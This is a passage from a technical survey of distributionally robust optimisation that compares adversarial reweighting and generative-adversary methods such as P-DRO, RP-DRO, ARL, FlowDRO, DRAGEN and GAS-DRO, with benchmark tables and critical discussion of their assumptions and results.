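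$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\psi:\ \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|p)\le\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_\psi}\big[\ell(x,y,\theta)\big].$$

The ambiguity set therefore contains only distributions that the network can represent and that lie within KL radius $\kappa$ of the data. Nobody knows how to solve the resulting optimisation problem directly for large networks, so P-DRO changes it in several steps.

P-DRO trains the learner on the real training examples and multiplies each loss by the likelihood ratio $q_\psi/p$. If the learner trained on sentences generated by the language model instead, it would learn from any nonsense the model produced. Although the adversary is a generative model, P-DRO uses it only to reweight existing examples, so, like the KL adversary, it cannot add a group that is missing from the training data.

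The true density $p$ is unknown, so the ratio needs a substitute for it. Before the game starts, Michel and colleagues fit the language model to the training data in the usual way. They call the fitted model $q_{\psi_0}$ and use the weight

$$\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)}.$$

The adversary starts as a copy of $q_{\psi_0}$, so every weight is 1 and the first step is ordinary training.

With this approximation, the weights may not average to one. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the data but the fitted model gives it 4%. If the adversary raises this to 40%, each member of the group gets a weight of 10 and every other example gets 0.625. The group then contributes 0.2 to the average weight and the rest contribute 0.61, so the average is 0.81 instead of 1, and the group counts for much less than the intended 40%.

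The next change concerns the KL limit. Keeping a network inside a KL ball is a hard optimisation problem in its own right, so P-DRO uses a fixed penalty $\tau$, which the paper calls the temperature. As with the KL adversary, a fixed $\tau$ does not hold the adversary at a constant radius. But it does reveal what the network should be aiming for. Ignoring the error in $q_{\psi_0}$, as the derivation eventually does, the adversary's objective is

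$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}[\ell]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|p)=-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*)+\text{constant},\qquad q^*\propto p\,e^{\ell/\tau}.$$

The target $q^*$ is the KL adversary's best response, which has exponential weights. Maximising the penalised loss brings the network's distribution as close to $q^*$ as the architecture allows.

Even this is difficult, because the expectation is over $q_\psi$, the distribution that is changing. Estimating its gradient requires samples from the language model, and the estimates are very noisy. Michel and colleagues therefore swap the two arguments and minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi)$, which is the same, up to a constant, as minimising

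$$-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_p\Big[e^{\ell/\tau}\log q_\psi(x,y)\Big],\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big].$$

This is weighted maximum likelihood. The language model trains as usual on real examples, except that the ones with high losses count for more.

Michel and colleagues call the swap "a rather crude approximation". The two directions would have the same solution if the network could match $q^*$ exactly, but the method relies on a network that can't. In the example with 1,000 reviews, the adversary that sees only the unusual word gives those 50 reviews a share of 43% under the original objective. Under the reversed objective, it matches the total probability that $q^*$ puts on them, which is only 10%. The odd reviews still get little weight (about 2%), but they pull the adversary away from the group it should have found. The game is also no longer zero-sum, since the adversary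 isn't maximising the learner's loss.

Finally, $Z$ is an average over the whole dataset, which would be too slow to compute at every step. Suppose one example in 100 has an exponential of 400 and the rest have an exponential of 1, so $Z$ is about 5. Just over half of all batches of 64 would contain none of the rare examples and give an estimate of 1. P-DRO therefore averages over the last few batches. With five batches, the chance of missing the rare examples falls to 4%, but the older losses come from an earlier version of the learner.

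Michel and colleagues built a problem small enough to train without the changes, to see whether they were worthwhile. It has 10,000 points in the plane from two domains, one 50 times larger than the other, and no straight line separates the classes well in both. The adversary is a single normal distribution, and only its centre can change. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

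| Training | Average | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.66 ± 0.10 | 49.75 ± 0.05 |
| Unmodified game, no limit on the adversary | 49.97 ± 0.10 | 49.85 ± 0.10 |
| Game with a KL limit | 76.63 ± 9.93 | 58.41 ± 9.25 |
| P-DRO's modified objective | 76.97 ± 0.43 | 64.32 ± 1.31 |

The unmodified game diverged every time and left a classifier no better than chance. The missing limit was partly responsible, since adding one raised worst-domain accuracy by almost 9 points. The modified objective added another 6 points and made the result far more repeatable. So, at least for adversaries this simple, stable training with the wrong objective worked better than unstable training with the right one.

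### RP-DRO: predicting the likelihood ratio directly

P-DRO trains a whole model of the data but uses it only to compute a ratio. In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022), Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig train a network to output the ratio directly. In this method, ratio-based P-DRO (RP-DRO), the network takes an input and its label and returns one score, $f_\psi(x,y)$. It can have almost any architecture, including that of an ordinary classifier. This matters for images because the generative image models the team tried as P-DRO adversaries were far too slow.

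Write $r_\psi$ for the ratio. Because the adversary's distribution is $r_\psi p$, its KL divergence from the data is $\mathbb{E}_p[r_\psi\log r_\psi]$, and the game becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_p\big[r_\psi\,\ell\big]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[r_\psi\log r_\psi\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_p[r_\psi]=1.$$

The constraint stops the adversary from raising the loss simply by giving every example a larger weight. Enforcing it exactly would mean running the network on the whole dataset at each step. RP-DRO enforces it within each minibatch. If $s_i$ is the network's score for example $i$, and the sum runs over the minibatch, the weights are

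$$\tilde r_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

For a batch of four examples with scores 0, 0, 0 and 2, the last gets a weight of 0.71 and the others get about 0.10 each. These are exponential weights again, but the exponent is the network's score instead of the example's loss. Two reviews that the network represents similarly get similar weights, even if the learner does much worse on one of them.

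Both players then take one gradient step on the same objective, in opposite directions. Every expectation is over the training data, so the adversary's gradient no longer requires samples from a changing distribution. There is therefore no reason to reverse the KL divergence, and the fitted model $q_{\psi_0}$ and the running estimate of $Z$ are no longer needed. In the example with 1,000 reviews, an RP-DRO adversary whose only input is the unusual word would again be trained towards the 43% share.

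The remaining approximation is that the weights are normalised within each batch. If the examples that deserve extra weight make up 5% of the data, 81% of batches of four contain none of them, but the weights in those batches still add up to one. With batches of 64, only 4% contain none. On one text dataset, worst-group accuracy was 37.5% with batches of 4, 41.7% with 16 and 44.2% with 64. The alternative is to penalise the adversary when the weights in a batch add up to too much or too little, but this did slightly worse and has an extra setting to tune.

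### Tests on reviews, tweets and photographs

The dataset in that test was BiasedSST, which the team made for the 2021 paper from a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They put "so ," at the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones, in both the training and validation data. The label and the presence of the word define four groups. In the test data, half the reviews with each label have the word, and the team reweights the average accuracy to match the training proportions. A classifier that looks only for "so" gets about 95% on average and 0% on the two rare groups. ERM scored 95.09% and 2.15%, which suggests it had learned little beyond checking for the word.

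Two sets of tweets provide a more realistic test. DWMW17 has about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech (6%), offensive (76%) or neither (18%). FDCL18 has about 100,000, labelled as hateful (5%), abusive (27%), normal (54%) or spam (14%). Earlier work had found that the toxic labels in such data correlate with features of dialects that minority groups speak, and that classifiers amplify this correlation. Michel and colleagues used an automatic dialect classifier to sort the tweets into four varieties of English, then formed groups by combining dialect and label. They merged test groups with fewer than 100 tweets. The dialect labels only roughly indicate who wrote a tweet, so the worst-group results are approximate.

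The 2022 paper compares the methods on BiasedSST, FDCL18 and the two image datasets from the previous section, Waterbirds and CelebA. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs. Only the method in the last row used group labels; the others did not use them even to choose settings or decide when to stop.

| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
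|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.15 ± 0.97 | 19.57 ± 7.00 | 68.32 ± 2.02 | 40.33 ± 2.29 |
| χ² reweighting | 4.65 ± 1.61 | 15.70 ± 2.56 | 68.54 ± 0.65 | 41.78 ± 2.03 |
| CVaR reweighting | 24.42 ± 6.82 | 11.19 ± 7.64 | 44.71 ± 14.27 | 36.00 ± 7.50 |
| KL reweighting | 28.11 ± 2.16 | 17.54 ± 6.41 | 72.21 ± 0.95 | 43.33 ± 3.58 |
| P-DRO | 34.98 ± 9.39 | 30.25 ± 10.13 | not run | not run |
| RP-DRO | 50.70 ± 7.33 | 53.52 ± 1.66 | 73.49 ± 3.01 | 55.78 ± 9.15 |
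| Group DRO, known groups | 67.71 ± 3.03 | 55.23 ± 3.97 | 85.60 ± 0.95 | 89.22 ± 0.90 |

Without group labels, RP-DRO scored highest on every dataset. It closed 95% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on FDCL18 and 74% on BiasedSST, but only about 30% on each image dataset. On Waterbirds, its lead over KL reweighting was smaller than the standard deviation of its score.

The evidence for P-DRO is weaker. It beat KL reweighting by 6.9 points on BiasedSST, but its results varied so much that this gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. Its best result was on DWMW17, where it reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.06%, compared with 53.19% for ERM and 74.50% for group DRO. Average accuracy there did not fall (69.69%, against 69.44% for ERM).

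Both methods lost average accuracy on the other text datasets. P-DRO lost 10.9 points on BiasedSST and 1.7 on FDCL18, while RP-DRO lost 8.5 and 4.9. On the image datasets, RP-DRO lost 2.8 points on CelebA and gained 0.9 on Waterbirds. Some loss is unavoidable on BiasedSST because the word "so" predicts the label when the groups appear in their training proportions. Group DRO lost twice as much as RP-DRO on that dataset.

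A side experiment raises doubts about P-DRO's premise that a good model of the data makes a good adversary. Michel and colleagues replaced the GPT-2-style model with a small recurrent network whose perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than four times higher (227.0 against 49.8). Worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST nevertheless rose to 43.68%. They reasonably take this as a sign that the importance weights make training tolerant of a poor generative model, but it also suggests that the generative model contributed little. RP-DRO, which dropped the generative model, performed better still.

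Another test bears on whether a network adversary gives more weight to systematic failures. Michel and colleagues took a BiasedSST classifier early in its RP-DRO training and listed the validation reviews with the highest adversarial weights and those with the highest losses. Positive reviews starting with "so" are 2.5% of the data, but they made up 26% of the most heavily weighted tenth and 9% of the tenth with the highest losses. All ten of the most heavily weighted reviews came from this group, compared with one of the ten with the highest losses. Other high-loss reviews were simply hard, such as "so, an absurdist comedy about alienation, separation and loss", which the dataset counts as negative. This is one checkpoint of one model, but it shows the adversary upweighting a rare group that nobody had identified for it. In a separate experiment, RP-DRO also handled randomly wrong labels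 much better than the other reweighting methods.

A large enough network could in principle learn to copy the KL adversary's weights exactly, which would cancel the advantage. Michel and colleagues think updating both players simultaneously prevents this, because the adversary never has time to reach its best response.

The comparison also depends on how the researchers chose which version of each model to keep. In the batch-size test, ERM scored 32.97% on BiasedSST, compared with 2.15% in the table, presumably because the team selected checkpoints differently. On FDCL18, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 19.57% to 34.07% in the 2021 paper when the team used group labels on the validation data to choose among models. That is higher than P-DRO's score without those labels, though well below RP-DRO's.

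### Other networks that learn the weights

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) came slightly earlier. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, wanted models that treat people fairly when the law or privacy rules forbid collecting data on race or sex. Their adversary reads an example and its label and outputs a number $f$ between 0 and 1, which becomes the weight

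$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

The weights average 2, and half of the total is always spread evenly across the examples, so the adversary controls only the other half. This keeps every example in training without a KL penalty.

Lahoti and colleagues call a group computationally identifiable if some function in a chosen family can pick out its members from the available data. ARL can protect only such groups. A larger family covers more groups but also makes it easier for the adversary to single out unusual individuals. On their small datasets, a linear adversary worked best.

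The datasets cover income (Adult), law school admission (LSAC) and reoffending (COMPAS). The researchers removed race and sex before training and used them only for evaluation. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The table gives the lowest AUC of any group and how accurately a linear model could predict race from the remaining data. The χ² column shows results for the method that Hashimoto and colleagues designed for fairness without group labels, tuned for overall AUC like the others.

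| Dataset | ERM | χ² reweighting | ARL | Accuracy at predicting race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 90% |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 94% |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 61% |

ARL helped a little on the datasets where race was easy to predict and did slightly worse than ERM on COMPAS, where race was harder to predict. This fits the theory, although a model can score highly at predicting race by always guessing the largest group. On Adult and LSAC, ARL also beat a method that set fixed weights inversely proportional to the true group sizes. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that ARL did better because it upweights members of a group only where the model performs poorly on them. Adding the worst-case player also raised overall AUC by about a point on both datasets.

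*Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (2023) describes a related minimax objective by Korakakis and Vlachos, which upweights examples to raise the training loss on natural language inference, the same task as MultiNLI.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) explicitly limits the adversary's complexity. It assumes that a simple feature, such as the background or the lighting, separates each real group from other examples with the same label. The adversary in its method, BR-DRO, takes as input only the label and the features in the learner's last layer. It is either a linear function with a penalty on large parameters or a small network with a penalty on how much information passes through its middle layer. The paper proves that, for a CVaR version of the problem, the error in estimating the worst-case loss from $n$ examples is of order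 $\sqrt{(\gamma+C)/n}$, where $\gamma$ limits the adversary's complexity and $C$ depends on the learner's complexity. Estimating this loss to a given accuracy therefore takes fewer examples when the adversary is simpler.

When the researchers tuned each method with group labels on the validation data, BR-DRO reached 86% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 80–81% on CelebA. CVaR reweighting, which is the same method with no limit on the adversary's complexity, reached 75.5% and 64.7%. The next table shows the results with no group labels for tuning, or only a tenth of them.

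| Method | Waterbirds, none | Waterbirds, a tenth | CelebA, none | CelebA, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR reweighting | 63.9 | 74.1 | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| JTT | 62.7 | 84.4 | 42.1 | 80.3 |
| BR-DRO, linear | 68.9 | 86.1 | 55.8 | 80.4 |
| BR-DRO, small network | 69.3 | 84.9 | 52.4 | 79.9 |

The simple adversary helps most when no group labels are available. But on CelebA, a tenth of the labels raised every method's score by more than 24 points, more than the gap between the best and worst methods in either column. BR-DRO's 55.8% without labels also almost exactly matches RP-DRO's score. Much of RP-DRO's shortfall on images may therefore come from tuning without group labels rather than from its adversary.

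Not having fixed groups can also be an advantage. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* evaluates models on CivilComments with added groups for comments that mention two identities, such as male and Christian. BR-DRO, which used no group labels in training, reached a worst-group accuracy of 62.5–62.9%. This was about the same as the 63.0% for group DRO, which had trained with labels for single identities.

It did not improve on ERM when the change was less like a change in group sizes. On satellite images from later years, the linear version scored 32.3% in the worst region and ERM scored 32.4%. On tissue slides from new hospitals, the linear version scored 71.2% and ERM scored 70.6%, a difference well within the spread between runs.

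### Tests since 2025

Later results support the general idea more than the original methods. On CelebA, group DRO with XRM's inferred groups scored 33 points higher than RP-DRO, and neither used human group labels. The set-ups differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On this benchmark, inferring the groups first and then solving the simpler game over them seems much more effective than training a network to choose the weights.

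*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, cites Chakrabarti's argument that ARL may lose track of some subgroups because the pattern of unfairness changes during training and between datasets. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026), ARL did worse on a set of face photographs than the paper's own method, which uses labels for other attributes to reduce the differences between groups. The two methods have different aims, since ARL is designed to raise the worst group's performance and may leave the gap between groups unchanged. Researchers still use this kind of adversary as a component. For instance, *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains its networks in a game where an adversary sets the weights of the training examples.

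There has been some theoretical progress on whether such games can converge. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) lists P-DRO among the problems that have a hidden convex–concave structure, given suitable regularisation. In the ratio version, the weighted loss is linear in the adversary's weights, and the usual classification loss is convex in the learner's output scores. The difficulty comes from the networks that turn parameters into weights and scores. This structure makes convergence more plausible than it looked in 2021, but it does not prove that P-DRO converges with its modified objective, which is no longer zero-sum.

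The most direct independent test of a trained adversary against exponential weights comes from reinforcement learning. In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) trained agents to explore mazes and to move a robot arm around walls, using only camera images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and reconstructs it, learned from the places the agent had visited and then supplied new goals. With ordinary training, the autoencoder mostly learned the places the agent visited often, so it kept generating goals nearby and exploration stalled.

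Castanet and colleagues added RP-DRO's adversary to give more weight to images that the autoencoder modelled badly. They compared this method, DRAG, with the existing method Skew-Fit, which they showed is equivalent to using the KL adversary's exponential weights. They measured the share of evenly spaced test goals that the agent could reach, with six runs in each environment. Skew-Fit often got past the point where ordinary training stalled, but its results were unstable. DRAG was more stable, and agents trained with it reached significantly more of the goals.

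The setting favours a worst-case player, because an agent that needs to explore should pay more attention to rare places. Exponential weights also work unusually badly here, since the data change as the agent learns and a small change in the loss can make any weight jump. A trained network changes the weights it assigns more gradually. Castanet and colleagues slowed it further by giving the adversary a much smaller learning rate than the autoencoder's, so some of the extra stability may come from the adversary's slowness rather than from the patterns it can represent.

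## The adversary as a generator of new data

P-DRO, RP-DRO and ARL train a network as the adversary, but that network can only reweight examples already in the training set. An adversary can instead create new examples with a generative model, a network trained to produce examples like those in its training data. The adversary adjusts this model until the learner does badly on the model's examples.

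The best argument for this approach is that it can generate plausible examples outside the training data. In the hospital whose records stop at age 80, a Wasserstein adversary may make a patient older without adjusting the other measurements. A generative model learns how these measurements vary together, so it can change them all at once. For photographs, it could vary the pose or the lighting instead of individual pixels.

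However, a model trained only on patients under 80 cannot learn what is unique to patients over 80. It can only extend the trends in its training data, and those trends may not continue past that age.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and its two directions treat new examples in opposite ways. The KL adversary has a limit on $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, an average over the adversary's distribution $q$. The other direction averages over the data:

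$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y)}{q(x,y)}\right].$$

A distribution with two possible outcomes, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the difference.

| Data: $a$, $b$ | Adversary: $a$, $b$ | KL from adversary to data | KL from data to adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | infinite | 0.105 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.693 | infinite |

In the first row the adversary gives a tenth of the probability to $b$, an outcome that never occurs in the data. The divergence from adversary to data includes the term $0.1\log(0.1/0)$, which is infinite. The divergence from data to adversary gives $b$ no weight, so it is only $\log(1/0.9)$. In the second row the adversary drops an outcome that does occur, and the results are reversed. Limiting $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ therefore prevents the adversary from adding new examples but lets it drop old ones. Limiting $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$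 lets it add new examples but requires it to keep some probability on every old one.

Limiting $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ does not control what the new examples look like. If the adversary leaves a share $1-\delta$ of its probability distributed like the data and puts the rest anywhere, the divergence is at most $-\log(1-\delta)$. With a limit of 0.1, it can put 9.5% of its probability on pure noise. If the loss is unbounded, so is the worst-case loss. Any constraint that keeps the new examples plausible must therefore come from the generator's architecture and training, which restrict what it can produce.

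### Learning where to move the data

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep the Wasserstein adversary but replace its separate search for each example with a single learned function. This function $T$, called a transport map, takes an example and returns its new position. With a squared-distance cost and penalty $\gamma$, the adversary solves

$$\max_T\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ell(T(x))-\gamma\,\|T(x)-x\|^2\big].$$

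In the earlier example with loss $z^2$ and $\gamma=5$, the solution is $T(z)=1.25z$. Sinha and colleagues run gradient ascent separately for each training point, whereas the learned map also works for points outside the training set. Applying it to new data therefore gives new samples from the worst-case distribution.

If the nominal distribution has a density, the search can be restricted to maps without excluding any candidate distributions. By Brenier's theorem, the optimal way to transport such a distribution to another sends each point to a single destination. If the nominal distribution is on finitely many points, transport may have to split the probability of one point among several destinations.

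Xu and colleagues' method, FlowDRO, moves each example along a path whose velocity comes from a neural network with parameters $\psi$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f_\psi(x,t),\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

The end of the path is $T(x)$. Models of this kind are called flows. Xie and Cheng (2025) explain in *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* that the equation can also be solved backwards in time, so the map is invertible. FlowDRO trains several short flows in sequence, each starting from the previous one's output. A separate flow can turn random noise into examples like the training data, which gives $T$ an unlimited supply of inputs.

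In one test, FlowDRO reduced a trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 87.0% to 24.2%. Two standard per-image attacks with the same average squared change reduced it to 61.4% and 41.6%. Part of the difference probably comes from sharing the perturbation budget across images, not from the flow. Classifiers that Xu and colleagues trained against the flow made fewer errors under strong attacks than those trained with Sinha and colleagues' method, and about as many under weak ones. Neither experiment tested a change of population.

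### Searching a generator's latent space

For the CIFAR-10 attack, the flow moved compressed versions of the images, which an autoencoder produced, rather than the pixels. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) had already used this idea in robotics. Its method, DRAGEN, trains a robot's control policy on a set of environments, such as objects to grasp. An autoencoder turns each environment into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and can turn codes back into environments. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around the codes of the training environments. Changing a mug's code, for example, might give the mug a smaller opening.

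The robot's cost in each environment comes from a simulator, which provides no gradient for the adversary to follow. DRAGEN therefore trains another network, $h$, to predict the cost from the code. Starting from the code $z_0$ of an existing environment, the adversary climbs

$$h(z)-\lambda\,\|z-z_0\|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty on distance. Ren and Majumdar also limit how steeply $h$ can change, so environments with very different predicted costs must be far apart in the latent space.

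In each round, DRAGEN measures the current policy's costs, retrains the autoencoder and the predictor, generates new environments, adds them to the training set and retrains the policy. The policy therefore learns from a growing mixture of old and new environments, not from the worst case alone.

One experiment helps to separate the adversary's contribution from the generator's. A policy had to swing up a pendulum and balance it, using a camera on the pendulum that faced a picture of a handwritten digit. Ren and Majumdar trained policies for seven digits on 200 MNIST images each, then tested them on USPS, a collection with different handwriting. Rewards were scaled so that 1 is roughly what a policy achieves without needing the camera. The average reward was 0.67 with no added images, 0.68 with images made by random changes to the codes, and 0.73 with DRAGEN. Random variation therefore accounted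 for only a small part of the gain, although the random version also lacked the cost predictor that shapes the latent space. DRAGEN without the limit on steepness scored 0.66, so the adversary did not help when distances in the latent space were less meaningful.

The gain also held on a real robot arm, where three policies trained with DRAGEN grasped 95–97.5% of 40 common objects. Policies trained without added objects grasped 82.5–85%, and those trained with objects assembled at random from simple shapes grasped 90%.

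### GAS-DRO and the limit on reconstruction loss

FlowDRO and DRAGEN both use the Wasserstein distance to limit the adversary. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) instead uses the generator's training loss. Its method, GAS-DRO, extends one from *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025), which worked only with diffusion models. GAS-DRO also works with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which can generate examples from random codes.

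A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a network sees examples with varying amounts of added noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate an example, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of $T$ steps. Its reconstruction loss $J(\psi)$ is a weighted average of the squared errors in its noise predictions on the training data. With $x$ standing for a whole example, including its label, GAS-DRO solves

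$$\min_\theta\ \max_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\psi}\big[\ell(x,\theta)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\psi)\le\epsilon.$$

The adversary may change the diffusion model in any way that still lets it denoise the training data well enough. Wen and Yang show that this also limits a KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\psi)\ \le\ J(\psi)+R+C.$$

Here $R$ is close to zero for a well-designed diffusion model, and $C$ does not depend on $\psi$. This direction of KL allows new examples. The bound requires $p$ to have a density, because $C$ is infinite if $p$ is a finite set of training points. In practice, the training set is used only to estimate $J$.

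To enforce the limit, the adversary maximises the expected loss minus $\mu J(\psi)$, where the dual variable $\mu$ is the price of reconstruction loss. After each update of the diffusion model, the price changes by the rule

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\{\mu+\eta\,(J(\psi)-\epsilon),\,0\},$$

with step size $\eta$. It rises when the model exceeds the budget and falls when there is room to spare.

The adversary also needs the gradient of an expected loss over examples that its own model generates. GAS-DRO uses the policy gradient, a standard tool in reinforcement learning:

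$$\nabla_\psi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x_0,\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x_0,\theta)\,\nabla_\psi\log q_\psi(x_{0:T})\big].$$

The path $x_{0:T}$ runs from pure noise, $x_T$, to the finished example, $x_0$. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution, so the log probability of the path is a sum of squared terms plus a constant, which is easy to differentiate. The update favours paths that end in examples with high losses, and it does not require the gradient of the loss with respect to the example.

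To stabilise these noisy gradients, Wen and Yang use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which reweights paths from a reference model by the ratio of their new to their old probabilities. PPO clips this ratio, to between 0.6 and 1.4 in their forecasting experiment, to limit how much the model gains from a large change in probability. They also trained only the last 15 of the 500 denoising steps to save computation.

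The learner then draws a new dataset from the adversary's model and trains on it with ordinary gradient steps.

### What the convergence theorems assume

The first of Wen and Yang's two theorems concerns the adversary. Averaged over $K$ updates of $\mu$, the adversary's expected loss falls short of the best achievable by at most order $1/\sqrt K$, and the reconstruction loss exceeds the budget by at most the same order. The theorem assumes that $J$ stays bounded, and its proof takes $\psi$ to be the exact maximiser of the penalised objective at every value of $\mu$. Finding that maximiser is a non-convex problem for a diffusion model, and the actual algorithm only takes gradient steps towards a solution.

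The second theorem, about the learner, assumes that the loss is bounded and that both the loss and its gradient change at a limited rate as $\theta$ changes. If the learner makes $H$ updates, each using $n$ generated examples, the average squared gradient of a smoothed version of the worst-case loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt H+1/\sqrt n$, plus a term proportional to the adversary's shortfall. The learner therefore gets close to a stationary point, which need not be the best solution.

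Both theorems are about the worst case among distributions the generator can represent. Wen and Yang show that if the true worst-case distribution is within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of one the generator can produce within its budget, the adversary's shortfall grows by at most $L_x\Gamma$, where $L_x$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the example. A designer can't measure $\Gamma$ for a future distribution without data from it.

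### The forecasting experiment

In the main experiment, a small recurrent network predicts the carbon intensity of electricity, in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, from its recent values. The training data are 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets have 312 sequences each and come from California in 2021 and 2022, and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom in each year from 2021 to 2024. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over the test sets, the error on the worst test set, and the computation used in training.

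| Method | Average error | Worst error | Time (s) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 | 12.2 |
| GAS-DRO, VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 | 5.8 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 | 0.4 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 | 11.6 |
| Diffusion augmentation, no adversary | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 | 0.4 |
| KL-DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 | 0.4 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 | 0.4 |
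| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 | 0.03 |

GAS-DRO with a diffusion model had a lower error than every earlier method on all 14 test sets, and its average error was 64% below ERM's. But adding samples from a diffusion model to the training data, with no adversary, achieved 62% of that improvement. This augmentation also had a lower average error than KL-DRO and Wasserstein DRO, and came close to P-DRO, whose adversary was also a diffusion model. Part of GAS-DRO's gain may therefore come from having more data, since there were only 438 training sequences. The adversary still seems to matter, since GAS-DRO's average error was 40% lower than with augmentation alone.

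Wen and Yang give a single result for each method and test set, with no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. A test set's Wasserstein distance from the training data was a poor guide to its difficulty. GAS-DRO's error was 0.0186 on Queensland in 2021, the furthest test set at a distance of 0.31, but 0.0509 on Queensland in 2023, at a distance of 0.20.

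### Cost, scale and correct labels

GAS-DRO with a diffusion model took 13 times as long to train as ERM, largely because generating examples is slow. The VAE version took about 3.5 times as long as ERM and had nearly the same average error as the diffusion version, so a diffusion model may not be worth the extra training time. The finished forecaster takes the same compute to run whichever method trained it.

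Most of the learners in these experiments are small. In Wen and Yang's image test, the classifier had one hidden layer of eight units and trained on 4,096 MNIST digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. GAS-DRO averaged 71.5% accuracy across clean and corrupted images from MNIST and USPS, compared with 68.3% for DRAGEN and 62.0% for ERM. The augmentation baseline only added slight random noise to the images, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the adversary and how much from the VAE. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) applies the diffusion-based set to forecasting demand for language-model servers, where underestimating demand can severely degrade the service and overestimating it mainly wastes money. The method did better in simulation than other forms of DRO and data augmentation, but here too the trained model was a forecaster, not a large language model.

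The generated examples may also be mislabelled. FlowDRO changes an image but keeps its label, and in one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the flow turns a 0 into an 8. This is useful in their privacy application, which aims to hide the original digit, but a classifier trained on the result would learn to label an 8 as a 0. The adversary's objective favours such errors, because a good classifier has a high loss on an 8 labelled as 0.

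In the forecasting experiment, GAS-DRO generates the whole sequence, including the value the learner must predict. The adversary can raise the loss with a realistic but difficult sequence, or with an ordinary one that ends in a wrong value. The limit on reconstruction loss should discourage wrong values, but Wen and Yang do not measure how often they occur.

DRAGEN avoids the problem because the simulator can measure the robot's performance in any environment the adversary generates. A misshapen mug may be unrealistic, but the simulator can still determine whether the robot grasped it. Adversaries that generate data are therefore easiest to justify for tasks where a simulator or another program can supply the correct answer.

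## The case that a worst-case player adds little to ordinary training

In Wen and Yang's forecasting experiment, adding generated data without an adversary gave more than half of GAS-DRO's improvement over ERM. Sceptics doubt more generally that the adversary is worth adding, but they tend to mix three claims. The first is that the DRO objective is equivalent to ERM's, so the same classifier is best under both. The second is that the objectives differ but training ends at the same model. The third is that DRO helps, but methods that need less computation help as much. Each claim needs its own evidence, and those who make the third usually concede that DRO can beat plain ERM.

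### An objective that ranks classifiers by average error

People who use a classifier mostly care about its error rate, which is its average 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). Hu, Niu and colleagues proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018) that ranking classifiers by their worst-case 0-1 loss against an adversary with an f-divergence limit gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate.

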